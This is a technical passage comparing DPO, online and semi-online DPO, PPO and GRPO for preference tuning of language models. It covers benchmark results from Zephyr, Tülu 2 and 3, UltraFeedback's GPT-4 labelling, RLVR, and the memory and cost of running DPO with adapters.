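The safety tests used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and harm. When DPO started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on unrelated data, only 55.4% of its answers were judged safe. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful. After three rounds, iterative DPO reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. PPO's answers were rated more helpful than those of any DPO version with a comparable safety rate.

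### Online and semi-online DPO

Iterative DPO replaces the whole dataset between rounds. Online DPO replaces the responses at every step. For the beach post, one step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes several summaries of the post.
2. A reward model scores them. The highest-scoring summary becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one becomes $y_l$.
3. The program computes the usual DPO loss on this pair, together with the pairs for the other prompts in the batch, and updates the policy.
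4. The program discards the summaries, and the updated policy answers the next batch of prompts.

Semi-online DPO uses two copies of the policy, one to generate responses and one to train. After every $s$ updates, the program copies the trained weights to the generator. With $s = 10$, the generator can answer ten batches of prompts between copies. Online DPO is the case $s = 1$. In offline DPO, the generator never receives new weights, so $s$ is infinite.

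In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat and maths. For chat, a reward model ranked the responses. For maths, a program checked each final answer against the known solution, and the team paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one.

They tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO as their reinforcement learning baseline. GRPO is a variant of PPO that needs no value network. It generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, their advantages are −2, −1 and 3.

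The first two columns of results show accuracy on maths problems, and the other two show scores on chat benchmarks. The team trained separate models for maths and chat.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
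| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | not tested | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In maths, semi-online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO, even when the generator was up to 100 updates out of date. The differences among the online and semi-online methods are small enough to be due to chance. In chat, both semi-online versions beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard, semi-online DPO closed only about 30% of the gap with $s = 10$ and about 72% with $s = 5$, while online DPO closed about 76%.

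The closest comparison with PPO itself is Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, in which the separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

Training on fresh responses restores some of what DPO had removed. The program has to generate text during training and needs a reward model or some other way to rank responses, though it still doesn't have to estimate advantages or clip ratios. Developers can't compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, because the responses don't exist yet. By the earlier byte count, a policy, reference model and reward model with 7 billion parameters each take 140 GB together. That is well below PPO's 252 GB, because there is no value network, but above the 112 GB that offline DPO can run in. A separate generator adds another 14 GB.

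Semi-online training recovers some speed, because the generator can work through many prompts in parallel without waiting for each update. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight more for generation, which is more hardware than a small group is likely to have.

DPO training often diverged suddenly, and the team had to change an optimiser setting to make this rarer. In maths, responses could shrink drastically if the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell too. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher, and $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. The familiar problem of chosen responses losing probability barely appeared in the maths runs, and adding a supervised term to prevent it brought no benefit.

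### Why do fresh responses help?

The advantage of online training is puzzling because the reward model usually learns from the same preference pairs as offline DPO, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under ideal conditions, much as Shi and colleagues did.

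Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the gap remains when offline and online training are otherwise nearly identical. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts both ways, using the DPO loss and the same starting checkpoint, settings and number of training steps. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model picked the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries across three random seeds. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels. Because both versions used the DPO loss, PPO's way of updating the policy can't fully explain the gap.

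One proposed cause is poor **coverage**, meaning that the fixed pairs don't include the kinds of responses the policy comes to write. The IPO paper's three-response example showed that an offline loss doesn't limit the probability of those responses, whereas PPO applies a KL penalty when the policy writes them too often.

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses rare, although its reward model had overrated some of them.

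Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh responses matter. They gave language models artificial goals based on response length and varied the age of PPO's samples. When the goal was to produce the shortest possible responses, which the reference model seldom did, fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter responses. When the goal was to match the average length in the data, freshness made almost no difference. The benefit was especially clear when most of the preference data differed from the reference model's responses.

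Tajwar and colleagues found the same advantage for fresh samples with two other online algorithms on AlpacaFarm's more realistic preferences. Their results fit the programming tests, where PPO's largest relative gain came on competition problems that the starting model almost never solved. But the samples can be slightly stale. PPO did no worse when it made eight updates on the same batch of responses, which is consistent with the success of semi-online DPO.

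Coverage explains only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues note that in earlier work, adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO narrowed the gap but did not close it. In their own tests, online and offline DPO used the same penalty. When they used a dataset whose summaries all came from the starting model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, online DPO from that model did no better than offline DPO. But an online round after offline DPO still helped, presumably because the policy had by then moved away from the text in the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues also generated their offline pairs with the starting model, but offline DPO still fell behind. Fixed pairs that suit the model at the start may become less useful as it changes.

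Online training's advantage doesn't seem to come just from supplying more examples. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO and saw almost no improvement.

Another explanation is that **a separate reward model generalises better** than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways of scoring responses, all trained on the same data. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences best, the sum of the policy's token log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward, which also includes the reference model, did worst. The order was the same when each score was used to pick the best of many new summaries. These results support the explanation, but DPO's scores were already less accurate on text similar to the training data, so unfamiliar responses are not the underlying cause.

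Swamy and colleagues think the gap may arise because judging is easier than generating. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, and a fairly simple rule might likewise be enough to recognise a good summary. Training a reward model first finds such a rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that score well under it. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly from the preference pairs, among many more possibilities. The logic is similar in Shi and colleagues' example with a few relevant features, where the reward model needs much less data than DPO.

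The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because no experiment has isolated it. In the summarisation tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This would happen if judging summaries is simple, but it could also happen if noisy labels limited every reward model equally. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation because it fits all their results and they found the least evidence against it.

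### Which tasks and which judge?

An average over many benchmarks can hide large differences between tasks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, so a positive number means PPO scored higher. It omits factuality because the difference there was never more than 0.7 points.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
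|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| Anthropic dialogue | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

The evidence for PPO is strongest in coding, where it led on every dataset, as it did in Xu and colleagues' larger models. It also tended to do better at reasoning, perhaps because the PPO models were more likely to write out their steps. DPO was usually more truthful, although PPO did better on UltraFeedback, the best dataset. PPO's average 2.3-point safety lead comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. Without it, the two methods are level on safety and show no clear difference in factuality or instruction following either.

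In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues' results favour training on responses generated during training over fixed pairs, but don't show that PPO beats online DPO. In open-ended dialogue, PPO has a modest lead. GPT-4 preferred Xu and colleagues' PPO model in 42% of comparisons and their DPO model in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

The choice of judge can change these conclusions. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, but by only 0.1 points across the whole instruction-following category. That category also includes IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum word count.

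AlpacaEval 2 scores can also continue to improve after further training has started to harm other skills. The UltraFeedback reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them made answers more appealing to AlpacaEval 2's judge, which is also a GPT-4 model. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising over three passes through the prompts, but the IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and the GSM8K score at the end of it. Weakening the KL penalty also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score while lowering maths accuracy.

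In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, the ranking of methods depended on the chat benchmark. Online DPO beat GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, but lost by 3.9 on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO on chat prompts raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4 but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, a drop that neither chat benchmark would have revealed. Training on chat and maths prompts together avoided this drop, scoring 57.1 on Arena-Hard and 57.3% on Math500.

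## How did offline losses spread through open models, and where are they used now?

Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, started the trend of training open models with DPO. A month later, Tülu 2 used DPO at 70 billion parameters, and in 2024 Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct. Controlled tests from 2024 onwards usually found PPO slightly better than DPO, but many developers of open models had already chosen DPO by then. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and DPO has become one stage in a longer training process.

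### Why did DPO take until autumn 2023?

Lambert recalls that after the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked.

The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. According to Lambert's *RLHF progress*, written for Interconnects when Tülu 2 came out, Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Many practitioners would have started from about $3\times10^{-4}$, which is 600 times higher. Rafailov and colleagues had already used a similar rate, $10^{-6}$, in the DPO paper, but rates in this range looked far too low to people used to other kinds of training.

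A later experiment shows how sensitive the result can be to the learning rate. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took a model that averaged 55.7 on their benchmarks and trained it for three epochs with a variant of DPO. The average fell to 53.4 at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and rose to 56.1 at $10^{-7}$. A group that tried only the higher rate could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

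Suitable data was also missing. Large preference datasets had been public for years, but they did not closely match what people wanted from a chatbot in 2023. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares the main ones. OpenAI's summarisation data cover a single task, with responses that average 37 tokens. Anthropic's helpfulness data cover general conversation, but the responses average only 95 tokens. The UltraFeedback dataset, released in October 2023, covers a much wider range of requests, and its responses average 305 tokens.

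### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback uses AI feedback, meaning that a language model gives the preference labels instead of people. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly picked four models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to weak models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each write a response. They also told the models to follow different principles, such as honesty or helpfulness, to make the responses more varied.

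GPT-4 then read all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It worked from a written description of each score and had to give a reason for every rating. Cui and colleagues presented the four responses together because GPT-4 might apply inconsistent standards across separate calls.

These scores still have to become preference pairs. Suppose four summaries of the beach post have average scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0. In Zephyr's version of the dataset, the first summary becomes $y_w$ and one of the other three, chosen at random, becomes $y_l$. The Zephyr team chose at random instead of always using the worst summary because they wanted more variety and harder comparisons. A third of the time, the pair is therefore 4.5 against 4.0, and GPT-4 might reverse that ranking if it scored the summaries again.

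To check GPT-4's labels, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would have given 33% agreement because ties were allowed. GPT-4 was about as reliable as another person on this test. But the varied biases of a large group of labellers partly cancel out, whereas any bias GPT-4 has toward a certain length or style affects the whole dataset.

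The dataset also includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models trained on the original version therefore have an unfair advantage on that benchmark.

### Zephyr-β

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face introduced Zephyr-β in *Zephyr*, a paper that also appeared in October 2023. They started from Mistral-7B, which they considered the best open base model of its size, and trained it in two stages.

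For supervised fine-tuning, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The first model, trained on the full set, made capitalization mistakes and would say it had no personal experiences when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization, filtered out unhelpful replies, and trained for one epoch on the roughly 200,000 conversations that remained.

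They then ran DPO for three epochs on the UltraFeedback pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 32 and a low learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. The team did not pay for human labels or generate any text during training.

The table compares Zephyr with other models of the time on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10. The first version of AlpacaEval, used here, compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model and doesn't adjust for length.

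| Model | Parameters | Preference tuning | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | 7 billion | DPO, AI feedback | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO, AI feedback | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | RLHF, human feedback | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly matched a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large and expensive collection of human preferences. The comparison is biased towards Zephyr because GPT-4 both labelled its training data and judged the answers. Interconnects describes this as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output, and that Zephyr was much worse than the commercial models at maths and coding. They did not try to make it safe.

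They also trained Mistral-7B in four ways to see how much DPO contributed, using one epoch for each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The supervised model was already close to Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench. One epoch of DPO raised its MT-Bench score by 0.36 points but its AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 percentage points, and each AlpacaEval figure has an uncertainty of more than one point. Imitating UltraFeedback's best responses made the model worse, so DPO's benefit must have come from comparing them with the rejected ones. Without supervised fine-tuning, the model failed to learn the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

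Three epochs of DPO raised the final model's scores by 0.70 points on MT-Bench and 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval over one epoch of supervised fine-tuning alone. By the end of the first DPO epoch, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, which would normally be a reason to stop. Tunstall and colleagues continued because the benchmark scores did not fall. The MT-Bench differences between their one-, two- and three-epoch runs were small enough to be noise, according to Interconnects.

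### Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters

Zephyr left open whether the method would work on much larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI answered this in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) with Tülu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2. They did supervised fine-tuning on their own mixture of 326,154 examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

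The settings worked at every size without further tuning. According to Interconnects, the 70-billion-parameter model came from the first run at that size that converged. The three epochs of DPO took about a week on 512 Google TPU cores.

| Size | MT-Bench before DPO | After | AlpacaEval before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6.30 | 6.27 | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| 13 billion | 6.70 | 7.00 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
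| 70 billion | 7.49 | 7.89 | 86.6% | 95.1% |

However, the 70-billion-parameter model's average across seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The only large drop was on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 53.6 to 35.8. The training data were mostly in English, so Ivison and colleagues suspect that DPO moved the model further from other languages, and they suggest adding multilingual data. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by about one point, entirely because of a higher AlpacaEval score. The model's answers also became about 40% longer, which probably helped raise that score because the benchmark did not adjust for length.

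Tülu 2 showed that DPO was stable at this scale and that GPT-4 rated the resulting answers higher. It offered little evidence that DPO improved a model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

In November 2023, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and that he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. He has since listed Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B, both from 2024, among the models that used DPO or a variant.

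Meta had the resources for PPO but chose DPO for Llama 3. Zephyr had used DPO in a single preference stage after one supervised stage, whereas Lambert and colleagues cite Llama 3 among the recipes that had moved to several rounds of training, a mixture of human and synthetic data, and more than one algorithm. Meta released the weights without the preference data, so other groups could use the model but not repeat its training.

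The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in November 2024 in an attempt to make a recipe of this kind fully public, including the data, code and intermediate models. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1's base models and extends the Tülu 2 recipe with a much larger preference dataset, a modified DPO loss and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

The team built the preference data with an updated version of UltraFeedback's method, using newer models to write the responses and GPT-4o to score them. They included responses from their own supervised model, usually paired with a response from another model. The final mixtures contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one. Several of their experiments are useful to anyone building such a dataset:

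- More distinct prompts improved the results, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining its responses left the average about the same.
- Including the model's own responses worked better than using only those of other models.
- The choice of judge hardly mattered. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, and those trained on labels from the open Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2.
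- Compared with training on UltraFeedback, the best mixture improved the average by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 points at 70 billion.

The team also built about 20,000 pairs to teach models to follow precise instructions. For each pair, they took a prompt with several requirements, had GPT-4o relax one of them, and used a response to the relaxed version as the rejected response to the original. These pairs improved scores on IFEval. Similar pairs for maths and coding did not help.

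The modified loss, length-normalised DPO, takes DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio, and divides it by the response's length in tokens:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big]$$

It combines SimPO's averaging over tokens with DPO's reference model. Averaging divides by the number of tokens, so $\beta$ has to be much larger than usual. A $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect as about 0.17 in ordinary DPO for two 30-token summaries, and about 0.017 for two 300-token answers.

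Lambert and colleagues chose this loss after a small comparison on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of their supervised model.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, but it also had the most attempts. Its scores varied by more than ten points depending on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs, while the best results of the four methods were within five points of each other. Ordinary DPO had one attempt and PPO had two, so the comparison is weak evidence of which loss is best when well tuned. SimPO's poor result is still notable because it had clearly won in its developers' tests.

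The learning rate was still hard to set at 70 billion parameters because the better choice depended on the preference mixture. With one mixture, $5\times10^{-7}$ scored 1.6 points higher than $2\times10^{-7}$, and with another it scored 3.2 points lower. So Zephyr's settings, which had transferred easily to Tülu 2, did not suit every case.

### Data, base model or optimiser?

Lambert argues that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. He also says that DPO's greatest effect was to make it easier to start experimenting with preference tuning. He worked on Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, so he saw much of this history directly, but mostly through projects that succeeded with DPO.

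UltraFeedback was also useful for PPO. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on it and three other public datasets, then ran PPO on UltraLM, a 13-billion-parameter model. UltraLM's average win rate on three chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Xwin-LM, which also used PPO, slightly outscored Tülu 2 on AlpacaEval at 70 billion parameters, 95.8% to 95.1%. PPO could therefore produce competitive open models in 2023. But Xwin-LM's developers published few details, as Interconnects notes, which made their success hard to copy.

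Better base models arrived at the same time as the new data, and their effect is harder to isolate. Zephyr and the smallest Tülu 2 model are the same size and were trained on the same preference dataset with nearly the same DPO settings, but Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and Tülu 2 scored 6.27. DPO raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score by 0.70 points and left Tülu 2's almost unchanged, yet it helped Tülu 2 more on AlpacaEval. The starting model clearly influences what DPO can add, but Zephyr had both a newer base model and different supervised data, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

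A proper test would train every combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two optimisers, with the same supervised data and an equal tuning budget for each. The controlled comparison of DPO and PPO covers part of this, and it found that changing the dataset improved results more than twice as much as changing the optimiser. No one has published the full test with the models of 2023.

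Even that experiment would explain only why the models were good, not why so many groups managed to train them. Explaining that would require knowing how many attempts and how much working time a new team needed with each method. The available evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that DPO was easier to get working. Tülu 2's developers copied another group's settings and succeeded quickly, while several capable teams had failed with PPO. Probably, data and base models account for most of the improvement in scores, and DPO's simplicity let many more groups benefit from them.

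### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some answers without any preference labels. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or check whether a response has exactly three paragraphs. Tülu 3's last training stage, which its developers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives the model a fixed reward when its response passes such a check and nothing otherwise. There is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit, although it can still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

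Many developers now run this kind of training with GRPO, which needs no value network because it compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight answers pass, those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25, before the usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then updates the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't identify which step went wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter model, dropping the value network saves about 112 GB by the earlier byte count, but the policy has to generate more text. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

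No program can decide which of the two beach summaries is better, so preference tuning still has a role in tasks like this. Tülu 3 runs DPO, then RLVR, and the table gives its average benchmark score after each stage. The largest model's average uses a slightly different set of benchmarks, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
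|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average score more than RLVR did in all three models. Much of DPO's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 12.4 to 33.5. Without that benchmark, DPO would have raised this model's average by 2.6 points instead of 4.1. DPO also raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 31.5 to 42.0, but lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 87.2.

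RLVR trained the models only on maths and precise instruction following, so an average over a dozen benchmarks understates its effect on those skills. In the 405-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. In the smaller models, RLVR added less than two points on the same test. The two stages therefore improved partly different skills, and their relative value depended on the model.

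Lambert and colleagues used a public recipe to train 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models from the same base models as Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. On benchmarks they chose themselves, their models beat Meta's models of the same sizes by about two points on average.

### Four recipes from 2025

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert lists four more recent families of open models that still use an offline loss.

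| Model | Developer and date | Preference step | Data | Place in the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, July 2025 | DPO | Reasoning traces | After supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, November 2025 | DPO | Reasoning traces, in pairs with a wide gap in quality | After supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI, November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO | Semi-online responses | Before a final RLVR stage |
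| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA, December 2025 | DPO and BCO together | Responses scored by a generative reward model | A single offline stage |

SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 were trained with DPO on responses that include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer. DPO is therefore now used for more than making chat answers more pleasant.

LFM2 combines Tülu 3's modified loss with semi-online data, which made up much or all of offline DPO's deficit in the controlled tests.

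NVIDIA calls Nemotron 3's method mixed preference optimisation. It combines DPO's comparison of pairs with BCO, an alternative to KTO that classifies single responses as good or bad. In principle, this should help with displacement, because BCO has a loss term for the chosen response alone, so a large fall in that response's probability would raise the loss. A generative reward model scores the responses, writing out its judgement as text instead of only producing a number.

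Lambert's list shows that several well-resourced teams still thought an offline stage worth running in late 2025, but it gives no scores for individual stages, so it doesn't show how much the offline stage contributed. It also shows no convergence on one version of the loss. IPO and KTO do not appear by name, though BCO serves much the same purpose as KTO.

### Delta Learning and Olmo 3's pairs

Olmo 3's preference data follow an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on training with weak data. As Lambert summarises it, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. In his example, Qwen3-32B writes the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, writes the rejected one. A developer who assumes the larger model's answer is better needs no judge to label the pair.

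Neither response has to be as good as what the model being trained can already write. Suppose the model's summaries deserve 6 out of 10, the chosen summary deserves 5 and the rejected one 2. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summary would pull the model down towards 5. DPO instead makes the model more likely to include whatever distinguishes the chosen summary from the rejected one, such as the fact that this is the poster's first date. If the model learns to do more of that, it can improve beyond both examples. Faults that the two summaries share have little effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

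This fits poorly with some earlier findings. Pairs written entirely by other models are off-policy, and Tülu 3's developers got better results when they included their own model's responses. They also suspected that UltraFeedback helped their 70-billion-parameter model less because weaker models had written most of the dataset's responses. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is also a concern because a good model would rarely write what a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes, so DPO would mostly be making unlikely text even less likely.

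The findings could still be compatible. UltraFeedback's rejected response is chosen at random from the three lower-scoring ones, so many pairs differ only slightly in quality, and GPT-4 may have put some in the wrong order. A large, reliable quality gap could make up for training on other models' text. To test this, a developer would have to vary the quality gap and the source of the responses separately, keeping the prompts and starting model the same.

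### A good model, but not the best one?

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO is rarely discussed in connection with the most capable systems because it is a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well for recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models and leave the model somewhat uneven. It may help less where the earlier stages are cleaner, and most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

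The controlled comparisons support him on offline DPO, which usually came second to PPO and to online methods. Tülu 3 is partly evidence against him, because its DPO stage added more than its reinforcement learning (RLVR) stage at every size, and at 70 billion parameters the RLVR stage left the average unchanged. But that stage covered a narrow set of skills, and the team says it chose DPO for its simplicity and efficiency, without investigating PPO more fully, which would have taken more resources. The results show that DPO was valuable in that recipe, but not whether more work on reinforcement learning would have produced a better model.

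The limit may also come more from the fixed dataset than from the loss. Online DPO was competitive with GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests. If that result holds for larger models, a developer could get past the limit by generating fresh responses while keeping the DPO loss, as LFM2 does in part.

Outsiders know little about what the closed laboratories do. Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena's leaderboard on 20 November 2024 and found that the data used after pretraining was not public for any of the top 50 models. Companies may describe a method in general terms without giving the data, the settings or the gain from each stage. Lambert's statement that most laboratories have moved on to other methods may well be right, but outsiders can't check it. A company that runs DPO as one of many stages would have little reason to announce it.

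## Who can now tune a model on preferences, and what follows for safety?

DPO matters more to people who lack staff and hardware than to Meta and NVIDIA, which had enough of both to do preference tuning without it. In 2026, a person with one consumer graphics card can run DPO on an open model with 7 billion parameters, and some companies will run a small job for less than $10. Getting a strong starting model, good preference pairs and a reliable way to judge the result is harder than running DPO. Outsiders can use DPO to study and improve safety training, but they can also release models with weak safeguards.

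### How adapters cut the memory

By the earlier byte count, DPO at 7 billion parameters needs at least 112 GB before activations, which is less than PPO's 252 GB but still too much for one 80 GB GPU.

Nearly all of this memory goes to weights that change during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

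$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter only 131,072. Developers set $B$ to zero at the start, so the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference model.

In a model with the dimensions of Llama-7B, rank-16 adapters on every weight matrix in the layers have about 40 million parameters in total. Training them takes 0.64 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, and the frozen weights take another 14 GB. The reference model takes no extra memory, because the program can compute its log-probabilities by switching the adapters off.

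Quantisation shrinks the frozen part by storing each weight with fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the 7 billion frozen weights take 3.5 GB.

| Way of running DPO at 7 billion parameters | Parameters trained | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, reference model loaded | 7 billion | 126 GB |
| Full training, reference log-probabilities stored | 7 billion | 112 GB |
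| Adapters on 16-bit weights | 40 million | about 14.6 GB |
| Adapters on 4-bit weights | 40 million | about 4.1 GB |

Both adapter versions fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card and leave some room for activations. But an adapter can make only low-rank changes to each matrix, so the result may differ from full training. Tunstall and colleagues trained all of Zephyr's weights and did not try LoRA, though they expected it to give similar results.

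Adapters save even more memory for PPO than for DPO. If the policy, value network and reward model each had their own adapters on one shared 16-bit model, PPO would need about 15.4 GB, compared with 14.6 GB for DPO. So for people who use adapters, memory is no longer much of a reason to prefer DPO. But PPO still has to generate text during training and has more settings to get right.

### What does a run cost?

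Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, a run costs $64 to $128.

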